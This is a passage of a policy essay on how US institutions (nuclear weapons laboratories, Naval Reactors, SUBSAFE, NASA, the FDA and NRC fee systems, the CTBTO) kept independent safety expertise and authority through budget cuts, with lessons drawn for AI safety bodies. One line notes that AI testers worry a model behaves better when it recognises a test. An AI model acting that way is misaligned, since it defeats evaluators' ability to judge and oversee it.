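The yearly assessment was part of a political bargain that may have mattered more than the assessment itself. Clinton wanted a test ban treaty, and senators would not approve one if they thought American weapons would decay without tests. He therefore attached conditions, known as safeguards. Under Safeguard F, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the energy and defense secretaries said that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon. In other safeguards, he promised the stewardship programme and modern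 laboratories that could attract scientists. The laboratory directors had leverage because they might tell a president who underfunded them that they could no longer vouch for the weapons.

The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999, but the yearly assessment that came out of the treaty bargain continued. Three years later, Congress wrote the assessment into law and added requirements for red teams and statements about scientific tools. The laboratories could therefore manage without the treaty. However, the US also continued its moratorium on testing, so the technical need for stewardship remained the same, and the Senate's vote doesn't show whether the laboratories could have managed without the assessment.

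Allies in Congress are another possible explanation. Los Alamos and Sandia's main site are in New Mexico. In 1995, Pete Domenici, a Republican senator from the state, became chairman of the subcommittee that wrote the weapons budget. Clinton issued his order the same year, and the cuts ended shortly afterward, so the timing fits both explanations equally well.

Congress's interest varied, though. In 1999 the Chiles Commission wanted legislators to reinvigorate their oversight of the weapons programme, which suggests that the laboratories had fewer attentive supporters than during the Cold War. A yearly report is useful then because it reaches Congress even when few members are thinking about the subject. But legislators who did not value the laboratories would have been unlikely to pass the 2002 law. As with the protected agencies that Lewis studied, Congress may have given the duty to organisations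 that it would have supported anyway.

The laboratories also had work to do, because the US still had thousands of ageing nuclear weapons. NASA had no such backlog after the Moon landing. Most plausibly, the ageing weapons created the need for experts, the treaty made that need politically harder to ignore, and the yearly assessment kept attention on it after the treaty had failed. Nobody can measure how much the assessment contributed, because no nuclear laboratory went through the same years without one.

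### Expertise that disappeared anyway

The Chiles Commission doubted that the Energy Department would manage to keep its nuclear weapons expertise, but did not think the programme was in crisis. Over 34% of the weapons workforce was older than 50, compared with slightly over 20% of scientists and engineers nationally. The commission received 5,733 replies to a survey of staff and spoke to more than 1,000 of them in small groups. Many doubted the government's commitment to nuclear deterrence, expected some sites to close or feared for their own jobs. Three years after the cuts had slowed, these worries gave the laboratories the image of a "sunset industry".

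The years without hiring had done damage that more money could not quickly repair. Engineering students no longer knew much about the laboratories, which had once been popular employers on campus. The laboratories also had to compete with technology companies during a boom in which starting salaries for computer science graduates rose 12% in one year. They could not hire foreign students for secret work, and these students made up a third or more of graduate enrolment in several relevant subjects. Some eligible new staff spent long periods on unrelated tasks while they waited for security clearance.

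Conditions were worse at the plants. In February 2001 the Foster Panel, an expert group that reviewed the state of the stockpile for Congress, told the Senate of growing deficiencies in weapons production, "deep morale and personnel problems" and missed milestones. By then the laboratory directors had signed several yearly assessments, but nobody had to attest that the plants could still make parts that weren't currently needed.

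Fogbank, a material whose composition is secret, is an essential part of the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. Y-12 made it in the 1980s, closed the production line in the 1990s and later dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, began work on refurbishing the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of how to make it, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left.

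NNSA recognised the danger at the start and made a sensible plan to build a new production line early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look for an easier substitute. But it carried out the plan badly. The new line, the first manufacturing facility built at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over which safety rules applied. NNSA stopped paying for the pilot plant in 2003 because it wanted the money for other weapons, and restarted the work in 2004. It turned to a substitute only late in the effort. The first refurbished W76 was finished in September 2008, a year late, and NNSA had spent $69 million on the problems with Fogbank.

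Sources disagree about how much of the delay was due to lost expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposed using Fogbank as an argument for new weapons and facilities, thought poor planning and "managerial incompetence" had mattered at least as much. GAO's account gives this view good support, since NNSA might have avoided the delay by following its own plan. But NNSA needed a plan only because it had failed to preserve the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. NNSA says the new Fogbank is as good as the original or better, so the loss was reversible, though recovery took extra time and money.

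Another material, the "binary" alloy that forms the cases around essential components of a nuclear weapon, took longer to recover. In November 2026, NNSA approved Y-12 to make it for the first time in 20 years. Until then the US had relied on a limited supply left from earlier production, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). Production had therefore been stopped for nearly as long as the law had required the yearly assessment. While the stored alloy lasted, the directors could vouch for the existing weapons even if no one knew how to make more of the alloy.

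The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that several administrations knew the US had to keep the ability to develop new warheads but gave it too little priority. Assessing old designs uses some, but not all, of the skills needed to create a new one. The staff of an AI safety body could similarly stay busy with a yearly report on known dangers while losing the ability to devise tests for new ones.

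The duty to assess a weapon also doesn't give anyone the power to stop work on it. When NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb, some tests failed, and both the Air Force and the reviewers at Livermore recommended delaying production for more testing. The reviewers had no authority to refuse approval, and NNSA went ahead to meet its schedule and carried out further tests later.

### Did the programme serve the laboratories?

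Critics of stewardship, many of them supporters of disarmament, say that the government won the laboratories' consent to a test ban by funding expensive machines. They argue that it could have maintained its weapons more cheaply by inspecting them and remaking worn parts to the original design, with much less new physics. The 1993 law gives the critics some support, because it lists new facilities and the preservation of expertise among the programme's purposes.

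Defenders can reply that exact copies are hard to make, as Fogbank showed. Suppliers close, and safety rules prohibit old methods. The Foster Panel warned in its final report that confidence in the weapons' "pedigree", their link to designs that had passed nuclear tests, was deteriorating. Someone has to judge whether a small change matters, and without nuclear tests that judgement depends on understanding the physics better than the original designers did.

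The critics have a stronger case about who checks the work. A laboratory director has to say whether the laboratory's own tools are adequate, which encourages the director to ask for better ones. The red teams come from laboratories paid by the same programme. Strategic Command has separate advisers, but GAO describes them as mostly retired employees of the laboratories and the armed services, or people who had held posts with major defence contractors. Few others know enough about nuclear weapons to do the job. AI testing could develop the same problem if nearly everyone qualified to judge a safety body had worked there or at the companies whose models it tests.

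None of this shows that the directors exaggerated problems. They could have caused a political crisis by claiming that only nuclear tests could settle some doubt, but by Medalia's count in 2007, the energy and defense secretaries had certified the stockpile without tests for 11 years in a row. A director who wanted more money had reason to sound worried about the tools but confident about the weapons.

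### Rivalry returns

The laboratories again operate amid nuclear rivalry. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement, and the Trump administration has lifted earlier restrictions on developing new warheads, according to *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report reposted by nuclear-news. China's growing arsenal is a further concern, although the administration is discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with Beijing (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). Any growth at the laboratories now is weak evidence of the yearly duty's effect, because the government would probably have funded that growth in an arms race anyway.

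Congress is a strong supporter again. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the defence authorisation act signed on 18 December 2025 protects and speeds up several nuclear programmes, though lawmakers seem to have little faith that the Pentagon and the Energy Department can deliver them. The act also kept the yearly assessment in force, moving it to a different part of the US legal code.

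Political support has not made every job safe. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed some of NNSA's newer employees, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. During the government shutdown that autumn, it sent most of NNSA's federal staff home without pay. The laboratories stayed open because their scientists work for contractors, not directly for the government.

Testing policy became uncertain in the same period. At the end of October 2025, Trump ordered the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department does this work. It adds that some people thought Trump meant explosions, while others thought he meant missiles. Statements from the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle which he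 meant. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the US resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up with American knowledge of nuclear weapons.

The government was still investing in substitutes for explosive tests in autumn 2026. A start-up was building a fusion plant in Albuquerque, due by the end of the decade, that would expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast. On 30 September, NNSA set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA Conducts Nonproliferation Experiment to Strengthen America’s Nuclear Explosion Detection Capabilities* (2026). If Trump orders an explosive nuclear test, Congress can compare his reasons with the latest reports from the laboratory directors, who must state every December whether the weapons need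 one.

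## How the US Navy kept independent safety authority

Reviewers at Livermore recommended delaying the B61 bomb for more tests but had no power to insist. The US Navy gives some of its engineers that power. An organisation called Naval Reactors controls the nuclear propulsion of the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, and a certification system called SUBSAFE protects submarines against flooding. Both kept their authority when American submarine building fell by 90% after the Cold War, and investigators later recommended them to NASA as examples of independent technical authority.

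### Naval Reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency whose reactor work later passed to the Department of Energy. President Reagan preserved this double role in an executive order that took effect on 1 February 1982, the year Rickover left. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires one person to direct the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion and serves for eight years.

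The Navy and energy secretaries need the president's approval to appoint a director, and they can end the director's term early only if both agree. A Navy secretary who wanted a more accommodating director would therefore have to persuade the energy secretary. This protects the director strongly against one impatient official, but less so against a president, who could press both secretaries to act.

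The director's powers cover a reactor's whole life, from research and design to repair and disposal. The director also sets and enforces safety standards, supervises training, has a say in who operates the reactors, and can go directly to either secretary.

Any later president could have revoked Reagan's order, but in October 1984 Congress passed a law keeping the order's terms in force "until changed by law". Congress kept the order in force when it put Naval Reactors under the new NNSA in 1999, and enacted the same protection again on 18 December 2025, according to the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

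A NASA team that studied the organisation found about 380 people at headquarters, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in field offices at shipyards, laboratories and contractors. Two laboratories with about 5,500 employees worked only for the programme. The director personally interviewed every officer who applied to run a reactor (NASA, 2003). Captains of nuclear ships wrote to the director every three months, or every month while their ship was under repair. Before a reactor started up for the first time, a headquarters team examined the crew and the director personally gave permission. The main contractors received a fixed fee on top of their costs and no bonuses, so they had less to gain from hurrying.

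### What SUBSAFE certifies

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard, 17 of them civilians (Eccles 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*). The Navy set up SUBSAFE two months later. SUBSAFE has the narrow aim of keeping seawater out of a submarine and making sure the crew can recover if some gets in.

Engineers draw a boundary around the parts that matter for this purpose. It includes the pressure hull, the systems that contain seawater or are exposed to it, and the equipment needed to recover from flooding. Other rules cover fire, weapons and the reactor. For parts inside the boundary, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning records of observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. A weld, for example, needs a record of the work and of its inspection. The Navy cannot certify a submarine without this evidence.

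Certification also has to be maintained. Workers who open up a certified system must document what they do until they have restored and retested it. Crews and shipyards repeat certain inspections at fixed intervals, and the Navy can forbid a submarine to dive if it has missed an inspection without an approved waiver.

NASA (2002) describes how the Navy divides responsibility for submarine safety. Programme managers build or overhaul submarines and manage cost and schedule. A separate engineering directorate controls the technical requirements, so a manager who wants an exception has to ask its engineers for one. An audit office checks whether people have followed the rules.

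The auditors periodically visit every organisation that does SUBSAFE work, including the Navy's own headquarters. They also examine each new submarine, and each one that has had more than six months of major work. After an overhaul they sample records from across the boat, then pick at least three critical components to trace. For each one, they check who installed it, who inspected the work, what qualifications those people had, where the metal came from and how it performed in toughness tests.

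### Who can keep a submarine in port

After a major overhaul, a submarine's crew rehearses a voyage while tied to the pier, in what is called a "fast cruise", before leaving for sea trials. Seven parties must agree before the fast cruise can begin: the ship, its squadron, the shipyard, the programme manager, the submarine directorate, and that directorate's technical and audit offices. Any of the seven can therefore keep the submarine in port.

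The auditors have less formal power over a new submarine. The official in charge of buying submarines makes the final decision after consulting the engineers and auditors, but the shipyard must first resolve certain audit findings to the Navy's satisfaction.

In 2002 the separation was also less complete than the rules suggest. Rear Admiral Phil Davis was in charge of buying submarines and also headed the directorate that contained the audit office, so the auditors' superior had schedules of his own to meet. The technical requirements were safer from this conflict of interest because a different admiral's directorate was responsible for them.

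### The safety record

The Navy has lost one nuclear submarine at sea since SUBSAFE began, USS Scorpion in May 1968. Scorpion had not completed SUBSAFE certification, and no certified submarine has sunk. SUBSAFE probably explains much of this record, but some of the early improvement came from taking fewer risks, because after the Thresher disaster the Navy also limited how deep each submarine could go until it had passed an independent recertification.

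By 2003, Naval Reactors had accumulated 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. This is much stronger evidence of safety than the Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger. The calculation used for the Shuttle gives an upper limit of about 0.055% on each reactor's yearly risk, or one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. The Navy then had 103 reactors, so its record was still consistent with an average of one accident every 17 or 18 years across the fleet.

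Even in SUBSAFE, incidents at shipyards in the mid-1980s suggested that people were paying less attention to safety. The Navy created the audit office in September 1985 to examine submarines before their sea trials, and from 1986 to 1988 a group of senior officials reviewed the whole programme. This lapse came before submarine orders collapsed, so the cuts of the 1990s cannot explain it. More than twenty years had passed since the Thresher disaster, and many of the people doing the work would not have remembered it.

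The Navy now tries to preserve that memory through training. Headquarters staff who work on submarines take a yearly course in which they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Naval Reactors, which had no accident of its own to study, taught a seminar on the Challenger disaster to more than 5,000 people between 1996 and 2003. NASA had no comparable compulsory course.

### When the Navy almost stopped buying submarines

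In the early 1990s, American submarine construction fell from five boats a year to one every two years. Electric Boat, a Connecticut shipbuilder that built only submarines, laid off workers and managers to survive. It considered critical skills as well as seniority when choosing whom to lay off, so it had more control over who left than NASA's Marshall centre did after Apollo.

The Navy's ship command, which employed SUBSAFE's engineers and auditors, shrank too. It removed layers of management and lost many engineers when four naval shipyards closed. By 1998 about 750 engineers a year were retiring or resigning. The command then got permission to exceed its staff ceiling, without a larger total budget, to hire recent graduates while experienced engineers could still train them. Hiring caught up with departures in 1999. By 2002 the command had recruited 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of 300.

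These figures cover the whole command, including people who worked on surface ships, so they do not show how many SUBSAFE auditors left. The Naval Reactors headcount dates from 2003, after the worst of the decline, so it does not show how much larger the organisation had been. There is therefore better evidence that the two systems kept their authority than that they kept their staff.

Because its headquarters had shrunk, the Navy let some shipyards approve minor departures from specifications, within written limits. Programme managers still could not waive SUBSAFE requirements on their own. NASA calls the system "relatively immune to budget pressures" and gives the reason as "no certification, no submarine". If the Navy had dismissed too many auditors, it would have had expensive submarines it could not send to sea. The Pentagon's operational test office had no such power to block weapons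 in 2025.

The auditors' work also fell less than construction did, because submarines already in service still needed certification after major overhauls. Naval Reactors had a fleet of working reactors to look after and many old ones to dispose of. By 2003 the programme had recycled 98 nuclear submarines.

It is harder to tell how much the law helped. Naval Reactors was backed by a statute and SUBSAFE was governed by a Navy manual, and both survived. Both controlled something the government still wanted. The Navy bought fewer submarines after the Soviet Union collapsed, but it did not give them up. An AI safety body might keep its authority in the same way if governments still used advanced AI after a race eased and could not deploy a model without the body's approval.

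Most of this account of the 1990s comes from NASA's visiting team, which had good access but was not a neutral auditor. Its Navy hosts checked the 2002 report for accuracy and supplied some of the wording. A more sceptical investigator might have found more damage.

### Why the Columbia board admired the Navy

NASA began studying the Navy in August 2002. The study team's first report was dated 20 December, six weeks before the space shuttle Columbia broke up. It suggested that NASA create a separately funded office to check compliance with safety rules. The team doubted that NASA could centralise technical authority as the Navy had.

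The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the safety office NASA created after Challenger had no direct authority over safety work across the agency. Safety staff at the field centres still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. GAO had recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA had never introduced it.

Shuttle managers could also excuse their own programme from its requirements. They had granted waivers for 3,233 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Board recommended that an independent technical authority control waivers instead, as the Navy's engineers did for SUBSAFE.

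Naval Reactors is a less convincing example than SUBSAFE of technical authority kept apart from programme management, although the Board cited both. NASA found that Naval Reactors managed its own programme as well as its own safety, which made it more like the Shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE. It was independent of the shipbuilders and the fleet, but its director was responsible for both delivering reactors and making them safe. Separating the two jobs therefore cannot be the main reason for its safety record. Naval reactors have large safety margins and usually give operators time to respond to a fault, while Challenger's crew had almost no time. Careful selection and training of staff probably helped as well.

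### What NASA copied

NASA's team outlined three ways to settle a safety dispute. In the first, the project manager hears everyone and decides. In the second, any participant can withhold agreement and send the dispute to a higher official. In the third, the project manager and two other managers must all agree on the decision. Each arrangement allows appeals to senior management, so the head of the agency could still overrule the engineers.

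After the Columbia accident, NASA opened an engineering and safety centre at Langley to investigate technical problems independently of its programmes. It also gave its chief engineer independent technical authority, exercised through specialists called warrant holders, a title the Navy already used. In 2006 NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, moved much of this authority to the field centres, whose engineers did not report to programme managers.

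That June, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the Shuttle Discovery because parts of its fuel tank could still shed foam. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the Shuttle. Discovery returned safely in July. The reform had brought the objection to the top of the agency before launch but had not given the objectors a veto. The engineers' warnings about Challenger's O-rings had not reached the top before that launch.

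The Shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing another crew, and retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the new structure worked. Even if one flight in ten had been fatal on average, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 10%. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting the Shuttle for damage in orbit, so part of any improvement came from engineering.

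### Would it work elsewhere?

In a hearing transcript published by the Department of Energy, a Naval Reactors official warned that the program's lessons "may not transfer from our organization to others", citing differences in mission, culture, leadership and experience.

One difference is how well the Navy understands what it regulates. Engineers base the specification for each new class of submarine on earlier ones, and Naval Reactors developed 27 reactor plant designs in about half a century. The Navy can enforce strict requirements because it knows that shipbuilders can meet them. NASA often set requirements as goals, expected some parts to miss them and issued waivers. An AI safety body would find strict rules even harder to enforce, since companies release new models every few months and nobody has a list of tests that proves a model safe. AISI's testers also have to worry that a model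 behaves better when it recognises a test.

A safety authority can also review proposals case by case instead of applying strict rules. When the Navy uses a technology with no proven method, its engineers review the contractor's proposed approach and approve or reject it. A safety body with legal authority could do the same with an AI company's plan for testing and controlling a model. It would have to rely more on judgement, so companies could dispute its refusals more easily.

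The Navy also owns the submarines it certifies. If an auditor delays one, the Navy bears much of the cost, and the shipyard cannot sell the boat to another customer. A government that delayed a commercial AI model would impose the cost on a private company with competitors, and would normally need a law to do so. The Navy's arrangement is therefore a closer guide to how a government might approve AI for its own use than to how it might regulate commercial models.

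Naval Reactors is difficult to judge from outside because most of its technical requirements are classified. It also gets little external review beyond the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews of new reactor designs and occasional GAO studies. A serious reactor accident would be hard to hide, so the main claim about its record is probably sound, but outsiders know much less about its near misses.

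SUBSAFE's worst known failure involved false evidence. For 30 years, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, supplied castings for submarine hulls even though many of the castings had failed laboratory tests. Bradken, the Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings, bought the foundry in 2008. According to the Department of Justice, the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified results for more than 240 batches. HeraldNet reported that these made up nearly half the high-yield steel Bradken produced for Navy submarines. Bradken paid $10.9 million to settle the government's claims in June 2020. Thomas received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine, according to the Defense Criminal Investigative Service's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

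Thomas often invented the results of toughness tests. A SUBSAFE auditor would have asked for those results and found a certificate showing that the steel had passed. Investigators established the extent of the fraud by comparing her certificates with the company's internal records. Prosecutors did not allege that any submarine part had failed, but the Navy had to spend more on maintenance to keep the boats seaworthy. In *Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications* (April 2022), the Department of Energy told its own sites to look for Bradken parts.

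The fraud continued through years of both heavy and light submarine building, so the cuts of the 1990s cannot explain it. More independence from programme managers would not have exposed it either, because the auditors relied on the supplier's own measurements. Independent tests on a sample of the castings might have caught it much earlier. An AI safety body that only reviewed companies' own test results would have the same weakness, however much legal power it had to refuse approval.

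## Funding and employing experts outside the annual budget

Independent tests of the Navy's steel castings would have cost money every year, even in years when they found nothing wrong. Most public bodies have to request such money in each budget, so one bad budget year can break up a team that took a decade to form.

Governments have tried several ways to protect experts from changes in the annual budget. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run, usually non-profit American organisation that works for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. A user fee is a charge on regulated companies that pays for the regulator's work. A treaty body is an international organisation that its member states fund jointly.

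| Method | Who pays | Who employs the experts | Who can cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC | A government sponsor, by contract | The private organisation | The sponsor or Congress |
| User fee | Regulated companies | The regulator | Congress or the president |
| Treaty body | Member states | The international organisation | The members together, or a large one that stops paying |

### The Aerospace Corporation and the Titan failures

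A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), such as a nuclear weapons laboratory, can pay more than the civil service, and its agreement with its sponsoring agency runs for up to five years at a time. In return for steady work, it cannot compete with companies for ordinary federal contracts, so it has little reason to please a manufacturer whose products it checks.

The Aerospace Corporation is an FFRDC that checks rockets and satellites for the US military and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites. Major General Ellen Pawlikowski, then the NRO's deputy director, writes in *Mission Assurance* that military officers change jobs often, while an Aerospace engineer can stay with a rocket for most or all of its development.

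Pawlikowski gives the example of an engine bearing that failed several test firings. Aerospace's engineers studied its design, materials and test data, and concluded that a change to a weaker material had probably caused the failures. Low pressure in a gearbox during the first firing had made the problem worse. The Air Force then checked the engines due to fly and replaced bearings where necessary.

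The Aerospace Corporation lost staff after the Cold War, when Congress was limiting how much work the Pentagon could give it and other federally funded research and development centres. The Air Force also loosened its checks in the early 1990s, during a wider reform of military purchasing. By the end of the decade, no single organisation was responsible for following a rocket from its design until its satellite reached orbit.

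In August 1998 a Titan IV rocket exploded moments after leaving Cape Canaveral. The Space Review lists the launch of another Titan IV, which carried a missile-warning satellite on 9 April 1999, among the decade's failures. Later that month, a misplaced decimal point in a third rocket's upper-stage software left a communications satellite in a useless orbit. Pawlikowski counts five major American launch failures in the late 1990s, including these three, and values the lost military and intelligence satellites at more than $3 billion.

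President Clinton asked the defense secretary to explain the failures. The U.S. Air Force (1999) reported that faulty engineering and workmanship contributed to the three Titan losses. A panel led by retired general Larry Welch finished the main inquiry, the Broad Area Review, in November 1999. The panel criticised the checking procedures that the reforms had left in place and recommended a return to earlier methods, with independent reviews and closer government involvement.

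The Air Force made one commander responsible for certifying each rocket a week or two before launch. Separate teams now check the work of the manufacturer and the programme office, and report to the commander, not to the programme. Crosslink, Aerospace's own magazine, describes the NRO's team as three groups of 10 to 12 people, drawn from Aerospace, contractors and outside experts. Half of them work on the team full time.

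The Air Force also changed how it paid for checking. In its first two rounds of contracts for the Delta IV and Atlas V, the rockets that replaced the Titan, it paid a fixed commercial price and bought checking one launch at a time, so a year with few launches could leave the checkers without work. In the third round, it paid a fixed price for the rockets and used a separate contract to reimburse the manufacturers for keeping engineers, facilities and data ready, however many launches there were. A government could fund AI testing the same way, with a standing budget for the testers and an extra payment for each model.

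Pawlikowski credits the restored checks with an unprecedented run of successful launches. But she worked for an agency that used them, and a better run was likely anyway after five failures so close together. The new rockets may also have been more reliable. Her article gives no staff numbers, so readers cannot tell how much of the trouble came from too few checkers and how much from poor procedures.

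FFRDC status helped Aerospace survive a decade of cuts, so the Air Force had an organisation to turn to when it wanted independent checking again. But that status had not kept the checking going in the meantime. A long agreement can delay a cut, but the sponsor still chooses what work to order and Congress still controls the money. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which also runs FFRDCs, had other government work and stayed open after Hegseth ended its support for the Pentagon's test office.

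### Fees at the nuclear and drug regulators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear reactors. Congress decides how much it may spend, and the NRC then sets its fees to recover most of that amount from the companies it regulates. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) cites a law that requires it to recover about 100% of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a budget of $971.5 million that year and put the exclusions at $152.1 million, so the share that fees had to cover was

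(971.5 − 152.1) / 971.5 ≈ 84%

Taxpayers pay for the excluded activities, which include work on nuclear exports and on rules for new types of reactor. Existing licence holders would have little reason to pay for them. An AI safety body funded by fees would have the same difficulty, because a company might pay for a test of its own model but not for research into dangers that no model yet poses.

Fee recovery gives Congress less reason to cut the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If Congress cut $10 million from its licensing and inspection work, nuclear companies would save the money through lower fees, and the federal deficit would hardly change. But this gives those companies a reason to lobby for a smaller regulator.

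The NRC's budget rose by $27.4 million, or about 3%, in fiscal year 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). More than half of the increase was for activities excluded from fees, so the amount that companies had to pay rose by only about 1.5%.

The president could still change how the fees worked. In May 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to cap what it charged for each review. The NRC (2026) told a Senate committee in June that the caps would make costs more predictable and the agency more efficient. But once a review reaches its cap, the NRC earns no fees for further work on it, which gives the agency a financial reason to stop asking questions even if its engineers still have some.

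By the late 1980s, drug applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had grown in number and complexity faster than its funding from Congress, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Yearly budgets also made it hard to hire and train reviewers. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewing their products.

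User fees paid for about 75% of the FDA's drug review programme in fiscal 2023, according to the Alliance for Patient Access's *FDA User Fee Programs* (2025). Fees of all kinds supply about half of the agency's total budget. RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees* puts the fee for a drug application that needs clinical data at $4.3 million in fiscal 2025.

Congress included safeguards against using fees to replace tax money. An FDA report lists three conditions that must be met each year before the agency can collect and spend drug fees. Congress must specify the fee amount in an appropriations act, and the FDA's ordinary funding and its spending of tax money on drug review must each be at least as high as in 1997, after an adjustment. If Congress cut the FDA's ordinary funding below its minimum, the agency would lose its fees too, and drug companies waiting for decisions would have good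 reason to complain.

However, the conditions protect only a minimum. *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) shows that the agency's regular budget grew from $6.05 billion in fiscal 2021 to $7.07 billion in 2026. Fee income from companies rose by more than 30%, while tax funding rose by about 2%, well below inflation. Companies therefore supplied well over four-fifths of the increase.

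The fees seem to have made reviews faster. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade group, says the fees largely ended the "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Americans later than people in other countries. The Alliance for Patient Access, an advocacy group, reports shorter average review times and credits the fees with keeping staffing steady. Both groups support the fees, but their account is plausible because the money came with deadlines. The FDA's usual goal is to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review.

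The deadlines are also where companies have the most influence. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* explains that industry pays fees in exchange for performance goals, which it negotiates with the FDA every five years. Other groups and the public can comment. Companies therefore help set the terms on which their regulator works, but this does not show that the FDA approves drugs it should reject. A company pays the review fee whatever the decision, so the FDA does not lose that fee by rejecting a drug. Deadlines could still do harm by encouraging reviewers to rush, since people notice a late decision right away, while a missed side effect may take years to appear.

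Companies also gain leverage because the fees expire. The FDA will lose its power to charge for drug reviews on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it, and the health secretary must send Congress the new agreements by 15 January. As talks began in 2025, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said he would like lower fees to help small companies and individual inventors.

The fees companies pay the FDA did not protect its workforce in 2025. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) reports that a reorganisation of the health department eliminated 3,500 FDA posts, nearly 20% of the agency's total. The department said it would spare drug reviewers, but ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned of disruption to both drug review and safety monitoring. Companies were still paying the fees, but the president's appointees decide how many people the agency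 may employ, and fees do not let it overrule them.

### Monitoring a treaty that is not in force

The test ban treaty that the US Senate rejected in 1999 has still not come into force, but the organisation that monitors it, the CTBTO, has operated in Vienna since March 1997. All 44 countries listed in the treaty must ratify it before it takes effect. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that nine have not ratified it or no longer count as having done so. Of these, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

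The CTBTO detects explosions from shock waves in the ground, sound under water and very low-frequency sound in the air. It also collects radioactive particles and gases, which help show whether an explosion was nuclear. At the end of 2025 it had 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. It employed 325 people on fixed-term contracts, 13 more than a year earlier, and had filled more than 95% of its posts.

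The 187 countries that have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty share the cost of its organisation, the CTBTO, so no single government can close it by leaving it out of a national budget. Its monitoring stations also have other uses, such as tsunami warnings, for which it agreed in 2025 to supply data to Cuba and Peru. Because countries signed the treaty after the Cold War, the CTBTO never depended on that rivalry for support and from the start had to find other reasons for countries to pay.

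It is vulnerable when a large contributor falls behind on payments. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States, which was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget, lost its vote in May 2007 because it owed $38 million. Officials warned that they could not finish the network without the money and that other countries might copy the United States. The network kept growing, so the damage was less than they feared.

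Payments have weakened again. The CTBTO had collected about 95% of its 2024 dollar dues by the end of 2024, but only 84% of its 2025 dollar dues by the end of 2025. The collection rate for the dues it charges in euros fell by a similar amount. If the dues matched the budget of about $139 million, roughly $22 million was unpaid. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 94 countries that had paid for 2026 in full by 26 July and 27 that had paid in part, including China and Russia. The United States was on neither list. It may have been late rather than refusing to pay, but Trump was talking at the time about resuming nuclear tests, which ought to make a monitoring network more valuable.

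The members also froze the 2026 budget in cash terms, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. They softened the effect by letting the CTBTO keep $12.4 million of an earlier surplus, most of it for maintaining stations. The organisation has been extending the life of its main equipment and delaying replacements, but says it cannot keep doing this once equipment is past its useful life. The EU, in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, shared advisers' concern about the freeze and urged all countries to pay what they owed.

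Some American critics want their government to attach conditions to its payments. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the US pays twice, because the Pentagon pays to run the American stations while American dues support stations elsewhere. It wants the CTBTO to cover most of the cost of the American stations, and it wants clear targets for any money the US contributes. The US can make such demands only because it pays so much of the bill.

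An international body for testing AI would be even more exposed to this problem. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so the body would most need money from the two governments with the most companies to protect.

### Model credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

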